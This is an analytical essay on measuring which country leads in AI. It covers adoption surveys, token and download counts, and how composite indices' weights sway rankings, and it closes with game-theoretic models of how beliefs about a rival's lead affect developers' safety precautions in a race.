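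Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and Britain was a great inventor and a great adopter in the first, so that case does little to separate the effects of invention and adoption. The Japanese case is more persuasive because many people at the time expected Japan's lead in electronics to make it the leading economy, and it didn't.

Ding (2024) applies the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into those that measure creating technology and those that measure spreading it. China's average rank was about 14th for creating technology and about 47th for spreading it. Ding calls this difference a diffusion deficit and concludes that counts of Chinese innovation overstate how much the country's economy will gain.

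The indicators predate chatbots and cover technology in general. A country that was slow to adopt cloud computing may be quicker with AI, which anyone with a phone can try. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding still described China as a fast follower in AI, but adoption there has grown a lot since.

### How many people use AI?

Estimates of the share of Chinese people who use AI range from 15 to 97.5 percent, but they don't all cover the same group. The lowest is a Microsoft figure cited in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the American think tank CSIS. China Innovation Watch reports a count of everyone who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months. S&P Global (2026) surveyed adults who are online. The highest, in Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026), comes from a survey of professionals by the recruitment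 platform Zhaopin, Peking University and others.

| Source | People counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in CSIS, November 2025 | Working-age people | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| China Innovation Watch, late 2025 | China: whole population. United States: working-age adults | 42.8% | 54.6% |
| S&P Global, August 2026 | Adults online | 89% | Not covered |
| Xinhua, November 2026 | Professionals, using AI at least weekly | 97.5% | Not covered |

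Only Microsoft applies one method to both the United States and China. It also sets a higher bar, counting only people who spend at least 90 minutes a month with AI, according to IP CloseUp's *Surprise Stats* (2026). Microsoft's figures for late 2025 (2026) show the American share rising from 26.3 percent to 28.3 percent, and it reached 31.3 percent early in 2026. Microsoft infers these shares partly from data its own products collect. That probably makes China harder to measure, because most people there use Chinese apps on their phones.

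The second row can't show which country is ahead, because the American figure is a share of working-age people and the Chinese figure is a share of everyone, including small children and the very old. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind, and the United States does have a 12-point lead in the table. But China had 602 million users in a population of about 1.4 billion. If two-thirds of that population is of working age, China would match the American 54.6 percent as long as about 85 percent of its users were of working age, which is quite plausible. China's growth is clearer, since it had 249 million users a year earlier.

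In September 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published *61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an AI think tank. Its headline called these figures "the number behind the real US-China AI divide" but didn't give the question, the sample or even which country has which figure, and their original source is unclear. The 26 resembles Microsoft's 26.3 percent for the United States, but Microsoft's figure for China was 15.4, so 61 and 26 can't both come from that comparison. They may not measure use at all. According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), 84 percent of Chinese respondents and 38 percent of Americans said AI products excite them, which is a divide in excitement rather than use. Until someone establishes what 61 and 26 measure, they aren't evidence that either country leads.

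### Trying AI and reorganising work

Surveys of firms can also mislead because a firm counts as an adopter whether three employees use a chatbot or AI has changed how the whole business runs. A 2024 survey of 1,600 decision makers for the software company SAS measured both use and full implementation. Technology Record's *China leads generative AI adoption while USA tops implementation* reports that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, but only 19 percent of Chinese organisations had fully implemented it, against 24 percent of American ones. So about a quarter of Chinese adopters had fully implemented it, compared with more than a third of American adopters.

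A March 2025 McKinsey survey can be used to argue that either country leads, depending on which figures an analyst quotes. CSIS reports that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China and 15 percent in North America regularly used AI for work, while 31 percent and 42 percent, respectively, used it for both work and personal purposes. These add up to McKinsey's totals of 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America, so the 25 and 15 percent apparently use AI only for work, and the share using it for work at all is nearly the same in both regions.

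The newest figures are higher but have the same weakness. KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, cited by Xinhua, found that 81 percent of Chinese enterprises had deployed AI agents in their IT departments, against 69 percent of its global sample. These figures compare China with the world, not with the United States, and cover only the department where agents are easiest to introduce. Samples also tend to favour big firms. In the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026*, 44 percent of respondents came from companies with more than 5,000 employees.

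Far fewer employers and workers report deeper use of AI than report any use. Zhaopin's survey of employers found that 59.7 percent had used "digital employees", but only 13.4 percent had added them to the formal headcount and set targets for them. McKinsey's *AI usage among white-collar workers and students in Hong Kong* (2026) found that 70 percent of white-collar workers used AI, but fewer than 25 percent used it across complete workflows. Adding a digital employee to the headcount doesn't guarantee a financial return, either. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a survey of 205 executives, many of whom could not work out the return on their AI projects.

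Suppose 80 percent of workers in country A use a chatbot, and each saves half an hour of a 40-hour week. In country B only 20 percent use AI, but their employers have reorganised the work around it and each saves eight hours. A's adoption rate is four times B's, but averaged over all workers, A saves 0.4 hours a week, or 1 percent of working time, while B saves 1.6 hours, or 4 percent. Ding's theory is about this kind of overall gain, but nearly all the surveys report adoption rates.

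### Downloads, tokens and robots

Some measures count what people do instead of surveying them. Downloads of open-weight models, for example, favour China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the largest family there. Luong argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which brings further adoption. But download counts don't measure use, since one person may download a model ten times and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers.

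Downloads don't measure quality either. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January, although the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, come closer to measuring actual use. Most of the headlines rely on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, and American models 19 trillion. OpenRouter's total of 172 trillion covers only its own traffic, though the article describes it as the worldwide total. In October 2025,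 Google alone reported processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 300 trillion a week.

The national totals also leave out much of OpenRouter's traffic. The Chinese and American figures for that week add up to 106 trillion, which leaves 66 trillion unassigned. The five most popular models, all Chinese, account for 82 of China's 86.7 trillion, so the totals probably cover only the models near the top of the chart. If the missing 66 trillion all went through American models, the two countries would be almost level. For the week of 7 to 13 September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gave 61.2 trillion to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones out of 127 trillion, and the same assumption would put the United States ahead. The remainder is surely split more evenly than that, so China probably did lead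 on the platform, but by much less than three or four to one.

Sometimes a model's country of origin is unknown. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) describes a model by an anonymous developer that reached nearly 14 trillion tokens within a week of its appearance, about as many as all the American models counted that week combined. Some testers suspected that the Chinese company MiniMax had made it.

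By the week to 22 November, Chinese models had led on OpenRouter for 30 weeks and processed 111 of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). This is good evidence that developers who shop around often choose Chinese models, but poor evidence about everyone else. *KI aus China?* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that German companies hardly use Chinese AI and that American providers are extending their lead. Token counts also give every token equal weight, so a cheap model sorting millions of emails outranks an expensive one designing a drug, and a model that needs more tokens for the same job looks more popular.

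China's lead looks largest when measured by robots. The Next Web, citing Stanford, reports that China installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. But China has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States fewer than 13 million, so the number of new robots per worker is similar. Also, many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

The count does fit a wider difference between the two countries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reproduces a RAND study in which Chinese AI developers were more often in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transport and energy, and American ones in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes China's different direction to constraints on its industry and to Beijing's policy. But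 RAND counted AI developers, and a country can have many robotics developers with few customers or with customers mainly abroad.

### Could the frontier matter first?

Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that the theory was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Earlier that year, Ding (2023) told the commission that advises Congress on China that it may be right to look at innovation first for questions such as a country's prestige.

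The strongest case for watching the frontier, which falls outside that limit, is that AI models, unlike steam engines, already do part of the research on their successors, so the leading country could pull further ahead. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. At today's pace, a follower can close that gap by waiting. If automated research fitted a year's progress into a month, a seven-month lag would equal seven years of progress at today's pace.

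Such a lead would also not need many users. A government that wanted to break into a rival's networks would need one very good model, enough chips to run it and a small staff. Measures of adoption would miss this capability, just as civilian use of nuclear technology would have been a poor guide to military power in 1945.

A supporter of Ding's theory can reply that better research produces better models, but hospitals and factories still have to change how they work before those models make anyone richer. Rivals can also copy what they see, as Chinese labs have done. But automated research may weaken this reply too. Ding's mechanism depends on a shortage of engineers who can adapt a technology to each workplace. If AI agents can do much of the adapting, the country with the best agents may also spread them fastest. The disagreement is then largely about whether a shortage of skilled people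 will still limit how fast AI spreads.

The frontier view implies that the follower's lag, and especially the forward-looking lag, will grow as labs hand more of their research to AI. Lags that stay at six to nine months for years would count against it. Researchers could also test the view without national statistics, by giving similar firms either the newest model or one from nine months earlier and measuring how much more the first group produces. If there is little difference, a national lead of a few months adds little to the economy, and what firms do with the models matters more.

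The most direct test of Ding's view is whether countries that use AI widely grow faster than countries that build it. One country to watch is the United Arab Emirates, which leads Microsoft's adoption ranking but builds none of the leading models. But rich countries adopt more AI and also differ in many other ways, so researchers would do better to compare the same industry across countries, measuring hours saved or work reorganised. Under Ding's theory, an invention can take decades to affect growth, so a few years without a pattern would be weak evidence against it, whereas a runaway lead at the frontier should show up in the lags within a year or two.

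## Can a composite AI index give a sounder ranking?

Countries rank differently on chips, researchers, patents, investment and adoption, so several organisations combine these measures into one score per country. Their general indices rank the United States first and China second. They differ on how far apart the two are, whether the gap is growing and who comes third, and much of that variation comes from choices that data can't settle.

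### From 42 indicators to one score

Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* included an early index, the AI Potential Index. It compared the United States and China on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gave the United States 33 points out of 100 and China 17. China led only in data, for which Ding used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy.

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is much larger. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how it ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators. They first put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

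score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

Stanford's team scores countries on each indicator from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. In 2023 the United States attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment and China $7.76 billion, so if the lowest country attracted almost none, the United States scored 100 on investment and China 11.5. The team then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each of eight groups, or pillars, and a weighted average of the pillars.

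| Pillar | Weight | What the indicators count |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, AI models, GitHub projects |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, semiconductor exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | National strategy, laws, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference submissions on the subject |
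| Education | 5.7% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Volume and tone of social media posts |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers |

Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the team used the median. The weights reflect data quality as well as each subject's importance. Three indicators got a weight of zero because their data covered fewer than 40 percent of the countries. The team calls infrastructure critical but limited its weight because it had no figures on data centres. It left out the share of businesses using AI because the surveys covered too few countries. The index therefore captures little about commercial data centres and nothing about adoption by firms, although both are central to arguments about who leads.

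An indicator's share of the total score is its weight multiplied by its pillar's weight. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, counts for 4.4 percent. The number of notable AI models counts for 3.7 percent, the same as the median download speed, and private investment for 3.6 percent. A country without a strategy could gain 4.4 points by publishing one, which is more than the United States got for its $67 billion of investment. In the 2023 ranking, 4.4 points also separated France in sixth place from Singapore in tenth.

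When a country has no figure for an indicator, the team enters the median of all the countries. This raises the scores of weak countries and lowers those of strong ones. Five indicators that rely on LinkedIn profiles carry about a tenth of the total weight. For four of them, LinkedIn's data covered only 69 percent of the countries in 2023, so about 11 of the 36 countries got the median.

Tortoise Media, a British news company, launched the Global AI Index in 2019, and the *Observer* now publishes it. According to Taiwan News, the latest edition covers 93 countries with 108 indicators from 24 sources, grouped into three pillars: implementation, innovation and investment. SecurityInformed (2024) explains that the index combines measures of scale, such as a country's total capacity, with measures of intensity, which are relative to its population or economy. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who ran the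 index at Tortoise, said in the interview *On the Global AI Index* (2020) that about 4.5 percent of the first edition's data was missing. IP Wave, a blog, reports that the makers fill gaps with estimates and give an indicator less weight when its data is incomplete.

A Chinese index from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) and Peking University scores 46 countries on 41 indicators in five areas, including international cooperation, according to 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. Other organisations avoid setting weights by hand. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. Digital Planet's *The Emerging Geography of AI*, a scorecard from Tufts University, also gives its four drivers equal weight. Equal weighting still involves a choice, though, because using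 four drivers rather than five makes each worth a quarter of the score instead of a fifth.

### Where the indices disagree

Stanford's two latest rankings and the Global AI Index give the same first two countries and little else.

| Country | Stanford, 2023 data | Stanford, 2024 data | Global AI Index, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | 4 |
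| India | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 5 |

India ranks third in Stanford's main ranking but 17th in the Global AI Index, apparently in large part because Stanford uses national totals, which favor a country of 1.4 billion people. In 2023 India ranked first in citations to AI conference papers and second in GitHub projects. The Global AI Index gives some weight to intensity, meaning AI activity relative to a country's size, which helps small, rich countries. Singapore was tenth in Stanford's ranking for 2023 but is third in the Global AI Index.

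Stanford also publishes a ranking per head of population, in which Luxembourg comes first, Singapore second and the United States third. If the two Stanford lists were combined, the ranking would depend heavily on the weight given to each. The United States leads Singapore 70.06 to 18.15 on totals but trails 27.29 to 43.72 per head. Singapore would pass the United States only if the per-head scores had more than 76 percent of the weight, but they would need no more than 36 percent for it to pass Britain, which was third on totals.

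The indices also differ on the size of the gap between the United States and China and on whether it is growing. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* gives Stanford's 2024 scores as 78.60 and 36.95, a gap of 41.65 points. ISTIC's gap that year was 19.96. Stanford's gap appeared to widen from 29.89 points in 2023, while ISTIC's narrowed from 22.02 in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025. ISTIC found that China had gained more than ten points on the United States in areas including patents per person, high-impact models and open-source activity, but had fallen further behind in venture investment.

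Part of the apparent widening may come from changes to Stanford's index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a streamlined set of indicators. The 2025 edition also revised the rankings for 2023, moving Britain from third to sixth and India from fourth to seventh. Indian newspapers could therefore report a jump from seventh to third, but India had risen only one place from its rank in the 2024 edition.

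The 0-to-100 scale can also lower a country's score while the country improves. By Stanford HAI's figures, private AI investment in China rose 60 percent, from $7.76 billion in 2023 to $12.4 billion in 2025. American investment more than quadrupled over the same period, to $285.9 billion, so China's score on this indicator would fall from 11.5 to 4.3. That is reasonable if leadership means relative position, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether Chinese labs had enough money to train a frontier model.

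Changing the scale can matter as much as changing the weights. If the country with the least investment raised $10 million in 2023, and the index used the logarithm of investment instead of the raw amount, China would score about 75 instead of 11.5. An analyst could therefore make China look close to the United States without changing the weights. A logarithmic scale treats each doubling as an equal step. It suits training compute, because a model's capability tends to rise with each multiple of compute, and it could be defended for investment too.

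An index can also measure something other than what its readers have in mind. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, ranks countries on how strong an AI economy they are building, with AI running factories, ports, power systems and hospitals. It puts China first with 96.0 points, South Korea second and Sweden third. The United States is not in the top eight.

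### Two countries and three scores

This invented example keeps the data fixed and changes only the scoring rules. Country A scores 90 on compute, 85 on models and 40 on adoption, and country B scores 50, 75 and 90. With equal weights, the countries tie at 71.7. The table also shows results for two other sets of weights and for a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

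| Weights for compute, models, adoption | Type of mean | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary | 71.7 | 71.7 | Tie |
| Equal | Geometric | 67.4 | 69.6 | B by 2.2 |
| 40, 40, 20 | Ordinary | 78.0 | 68.0 | A by 10 |
| 40, 40, 20 | Geometric | 74.8 | 66.1 | A by 8.7 |
| 25, 25, 50 | Ordinary | 63.8 | 76.3 | B by 12.5 |
| 25, 25, 50 | Geometric | 59.1 | 74.2 | B by 15.1 |

Someone who thinks frontier models matter most would choose weights like 40, 40 and 20, while a follower of Ding might choose 25, 25 and 50. Neither choice is a mistake, but each puts a different country comfortably ahead.

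The geometric mean always helps B here because B's scores are more even. With an ordinary mean, A's 90 on compute fully makes up for its 40 on adoption. A geometric mean penalises the low score, which makes sense if the components depend on one another, as when chips bring no economic benefit until somebody uses them, but less sense if a country could buy or borrow what it lacks.

A leads B by 40 points on compute and 10 on models, and trails by 50 on adoption. On the ordinary mean, A's lead is therefore

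40 × (compute weight) + 10 × (models weight) − 50 × (adoption weight).

If adoption has less than a sixth of the weight, A leads however the analyst divides the rest. If adoption has more than four ninths, B leads. Between those points, the result depends on the split between compute and models. If every combination of the three weights were equally likely, A would lead about 54 percent of the time. An analyst could honestly report only that the two are level overall and very different in kind.

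### Testing how fragile a ranking is

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, recommends an uncertainty analysis for every index. The index's makers list each choice they could reasonably have made differently: which indicators to include, how to fill gaps, how to scale the data, which weights to use and how to combine the scores. They then recompute the index hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of these choices. The spread of ranks each country gets shows how uncertain its place is.

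Sensitivity analysis then shows which choice causes most of the spread. One measure is the share of the variance that remains after averaging over all the other choices. In the table, A's lead runs from +10 to −15.1. Averaging the lead over the two types of mean gives −1.1, +9.3 and −13.8 for the three sets of weights, nearly as wide a spread. Averaging it over the three sets of weights gives −0.8 and −2.9 for the two types of mean, which hardly differ. The weights account for about 99 percent of the variance and the type of mean for about 1 percent. The makers of this index would do better to debate the weights than the type of mean, although the type of mean decides the order when the weights are equal.

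In the 2023 data for Stanford's ranking, the United States leads China by 79.20 to 53.08 on the innovation sub-index and by 59.27 to 27.09 on economic competitiveness, and it also ranks first on policy and public engagement. No weighting of these three sub-indices would put China ahead. An analyst could put China first only by weighting individual indicators instead and giving most of the weight to papers and patents, where China leads.

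Britain's third place that year was much weaker. Britain led India by 1.67 points, and 2.6 of its 27.21 points came from having the most AI degree programmes taught in English, where it has an obvious advantage that has little to do with AI. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can change the order below the top few countries, and they let users of the online tool set their own. They left a way to test the effect of filling data gaps with medians for a future version.

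Outsiders can also check an index. The Joint Research Centre audits other organisations' indices, including the Global Innovation Index that Ding used to measure China's diffusion deficit. According to WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), the makers followed the centre's advice and now put all 78 indicators on a 0-to-100 scale, so that each indicator's contribution is easier to see. An audit of this kind can show that a ranking doesn't depend on one odd indicator or one missing figure, but not that the index measures leadership, because an index of the wrong things can also be stable.

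### What carries over from measuring national power

The problem of arbitrary weights carries over almost unchanged from power indices to AI indices. Kitchen objected that power indices have no common standard for comparing different resources, and Stanford's index has to compare AI models with dollars and laws. Its weights imply an exchange rate between them. If the lowest national totals in 2023 were zero, one extra notable model counted as much as $1.1 billion of private investment. That rate follows from the weights and the largest national totals, 61 models and $67 billion, so it changes every year without anyone on the team choosing it.

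Double counting carries over to composite indexes too. Half of CINC's components were headcounts. In Stanford's index, journal and conference papers and their citations have 11.8 percent of the total weight, and conference submissions on responsible AI have another 5.7 percent. Counts of AI models have 4.9 percent. The number of a country's supercomputers and their combined speed, both taken from the same list, have 8.8 percent. Some overlap is useful, because two imperfect measures of one thing can be more accurate together than either is alone, but it should be deliberate. Stanford's team did allow for overlap when it set a low weight for responsible AI.

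Statisticians can instead derive weights from the data with methods such as principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of indicators that best captures the differences between countries. This would probably make double counting worse, because indicators that rise and fall together get large weights, and indicators that measure the same thing tend to rise and fall together. Fattorini and colleagues reject the method for a different reason, which is that its results are hard to interpret.

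Adding up components also hides the power of a country that controls something others can't do without. Taiwan is 16th in the Global AI Index, behind Finland and Saudi Arabia, although TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The index ranks Taiwan seventh for infrastructure but averages this with 30th place for its commercial ecosystem and 33rd for talent. One question Kitchen wants analysts to ask before choosing a statistic is whether a field has monopolies or chokepoints. A weighted average can't represent these, because low scores elsewhere can offset any strength.

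Kitchen also warns that officials who keep consulting a ranking may start trying to improve the ranking itself. Taiwan News quotes Chiou Chyou-huey, a senior industry official in Taiwan, describing talent, commerce and development as the bottlenecks that keep Taiwan out of the top ten. Training more engineers is sensible regardless of the index, but Stanford's weights would also reward a government for passing AI laws and for getting members of parliament to mention AI more often, whether or not either did any good. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and adoption from indices of governance, and lists Stanford's ranking among the first kind, although policy and governance account for 11.4 percent of its weight.

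For the most part, an AI index is harder to test than an index of national power. Scholars of power could compare CINC and net resources with the record of wars. AI has no similar list of contests with agreed winners, so we can't check whether Stanford or ISTIC is right about the direction of the gap. Researchers could freeze an index today and later check whether it predicted something it leaves out, such as each country's share of the world's AI revenue in 2029. But this test would mostly separate large economies from small ones, and it would provide only one observation on the United States and China.

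AI also changes faster than steel production or army size. Stanford HAI has promised to update its tool by the end of 2026, but the ranking it released in November 2025 covers 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The proxies become outdated too. The number of phone users was a plausible proxy for data in 2018, when much of the excitement about Chinese AI concerned apps and face recognition, but it is a poor measure of the text and code that today's models learn from.

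Secrecy is a problem for both kinds of index. A government can hide its military budget but can't easily hide an army for long, whereas an AI developer can use the best model in the world in-house for weeks without any public indicator changing. Stanford's rule that all its data must be public makes its index easier to check, but also means it misses such models.

Above all, other countries can copy AI capabilities. It made sense for CINC to credit steel to the country that produced it, because steel can't be copied. Stanford and ISTIC credit a model to its country of origin, but once a developer publishes the weights, a company in Brazil, for example, can run the model too. That raises Brazil's capability but not its score for models. Compute is more like steel, because two countries can't use the same chip at the same time. The lessons from measuring national power therefore apply better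 to counts of chips than to counts of models.

### Do fitted scales avoid the weighting problem?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks without assigned weights, because Epoch AI estimates each one's difficulty and slope from the models' results. This solves two problems that national indices handle badly. Epoch estimates a model's capability from the tests it took, instead of filling in the median score for those it missed. And a test counts as hard when strong models fail it, so no panel has to judge its difficulty.

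But the method still weights some tests more than others. In the standard version of item response theory, a test's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to the test's slope. If Epoch's fit follows that rule, ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, has about 2.6 times the influence of WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08. A test gets a steep slope when its results closely follow the capability that all the tests together imply. What counts as general capability therefore depends on which tests are in the collection, and a test of something unusual will tend to get a shallow slope and little influence.

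In a hypothetical example, one model solves 80 percent of mathematics problems and 20 percent of hacking problems, and another does the reverse. With ten tests of equal difficulty and slope, five of each kind, they tie. With eight mathematics tests and two hacking tests, the first model averages 68 percent and the second 32 percent. The fitted scale then gives the first model about 4.5 times the second's odds of solving a typical task. With eight hacking tests and two mathematics tests, the ratio reverses. Whoever collects the tests implicitly sets the weights by deciding how many of each kind to include, and Epoch's general index contained almost no hacking tests.

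Unlike national indices, fitted scales can be checked against results that weren't used to build them. Researchers can hide a model's score on one benchmark, predict it from the others and count how often the prediction is close. Failures would show that one number isn't enough to describe a model's ability, as might happen with a model that is excellent at building web pages and poor at breaking into networks. Researchers can't simply apply this method to countries, though, because it requires every test-taker to attempt the same kinds of task. Patents, data centres and laws aren't tasks of this sort, so the maker of a national index still has to decide how much weight to give each.

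## How do beliefs about who leads affect safety in a race?

A developer that believes a rival is close may cut its safety work to stay in front, and one that believes it is far ahead may slow down. Errors in measuring the lead can therefore make a race more dangerous, whoever is ahead. Mathematical models of races differ on whether rivals race more safely when they know each other's position, mainly because their assumptions differ about luck and whether rivals can react to each other. Most are also built on the assumption that beliefs are right on average, which is not true of developers who rely on a biased metric.

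### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

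A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium for two teams is as follows, with every safety level capped at 1.

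| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / 2e |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e for the leader |

The formula for the leader's safety level follows from what the follower could gain by overtaking. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower does better by overtaking when s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, that is, when s is more than Δ / e, so the leader sets its safety no higher than Δ / e.

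Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.5, so A wins and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If both know both capabilities, B drops all precautions and A lowers its safety level to 0.2 to stay just ahead, which raises the risk to 80 percent.

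| What each team knows | A has 1.2, B has 1.0 | A has 1.8, B has 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 0% | 42% |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the race is safer if the teams are far apart and much more dangerous if they are close. In this example, that knowledge increases the danger on average. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing.

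When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes big risks only if its capability is low, which means every team's capability is low. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the top two are close, which happens more often. If µ rises from 2 to 4, the average risk falls from 33 to 8 percent when teams know only their own capabilities, but only from 42 to 23 percent when they also know each other's.

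Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the average risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 42 percent when they also know their rivals'. Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout the model. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can look up their rivals' benchmark scores and estimates of their compute, so they are closer to public knowledge.

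### How much luck decides

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

P(A wins) = e^(m·k_A) / (e^(m·k_A) + e^(m·k_B)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity. This is the same curve as in Elo scores. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With m at 2, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55 percent of the time, and with m at 6 it wins 65 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the state in front always wins and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

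In this model, states that learn a rival's capability compete less if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plot of the risk for µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

The case for openness about capabilities is stronger when luck plays a large part in a race. If cutting safety adds only a few percentage points to a state's chance of winning, two states that know they are level have little reason to do it. Under secrecy, a state that knows its own capability is low, but not that its rival is far ahead, may cut safety to try to catch up, and with some luck it may win with a badly tested system.

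Their crossover at 6 and the size of the difference both depend on the values they chose. For the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which exclude luck, give a risk of 49 percent under both private and public knowledge. So in this example openness is worse only over a middle range of decisiveness, and the risks are equal at the extreme. When capability matters more, as with µ = 4 above, openness is still clearly worse at the extreme.

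Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. The link between compute and the best result a lab can get suggests that the race is fairly decisive, but DeepSeek's success with far less compute suggests that the outcome also depends a good deal on luck or on skill that capability estimates miss.

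Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if the second-place lab trained and ran dangerous models too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. If each state contributes half of the overall safety and enmity is at its maximum, states that don't know their capabilities can choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

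### When rivals can react

Both of these models let each side choose its safety once, but developers revise their plans every few months and can respond to rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research.

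Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results for a constant risk of disaster above the safe level:

- below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms race;
- between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other;
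- above 1, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

In the middle range, both firms would usually prefer to keep pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Each firm holds back because getting caught speeding up would start a race.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If new models stay hidden for six months and safety research advances at half speed, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Restraint therefore lasts in the middle range of risk only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' advice for races with high enmity.

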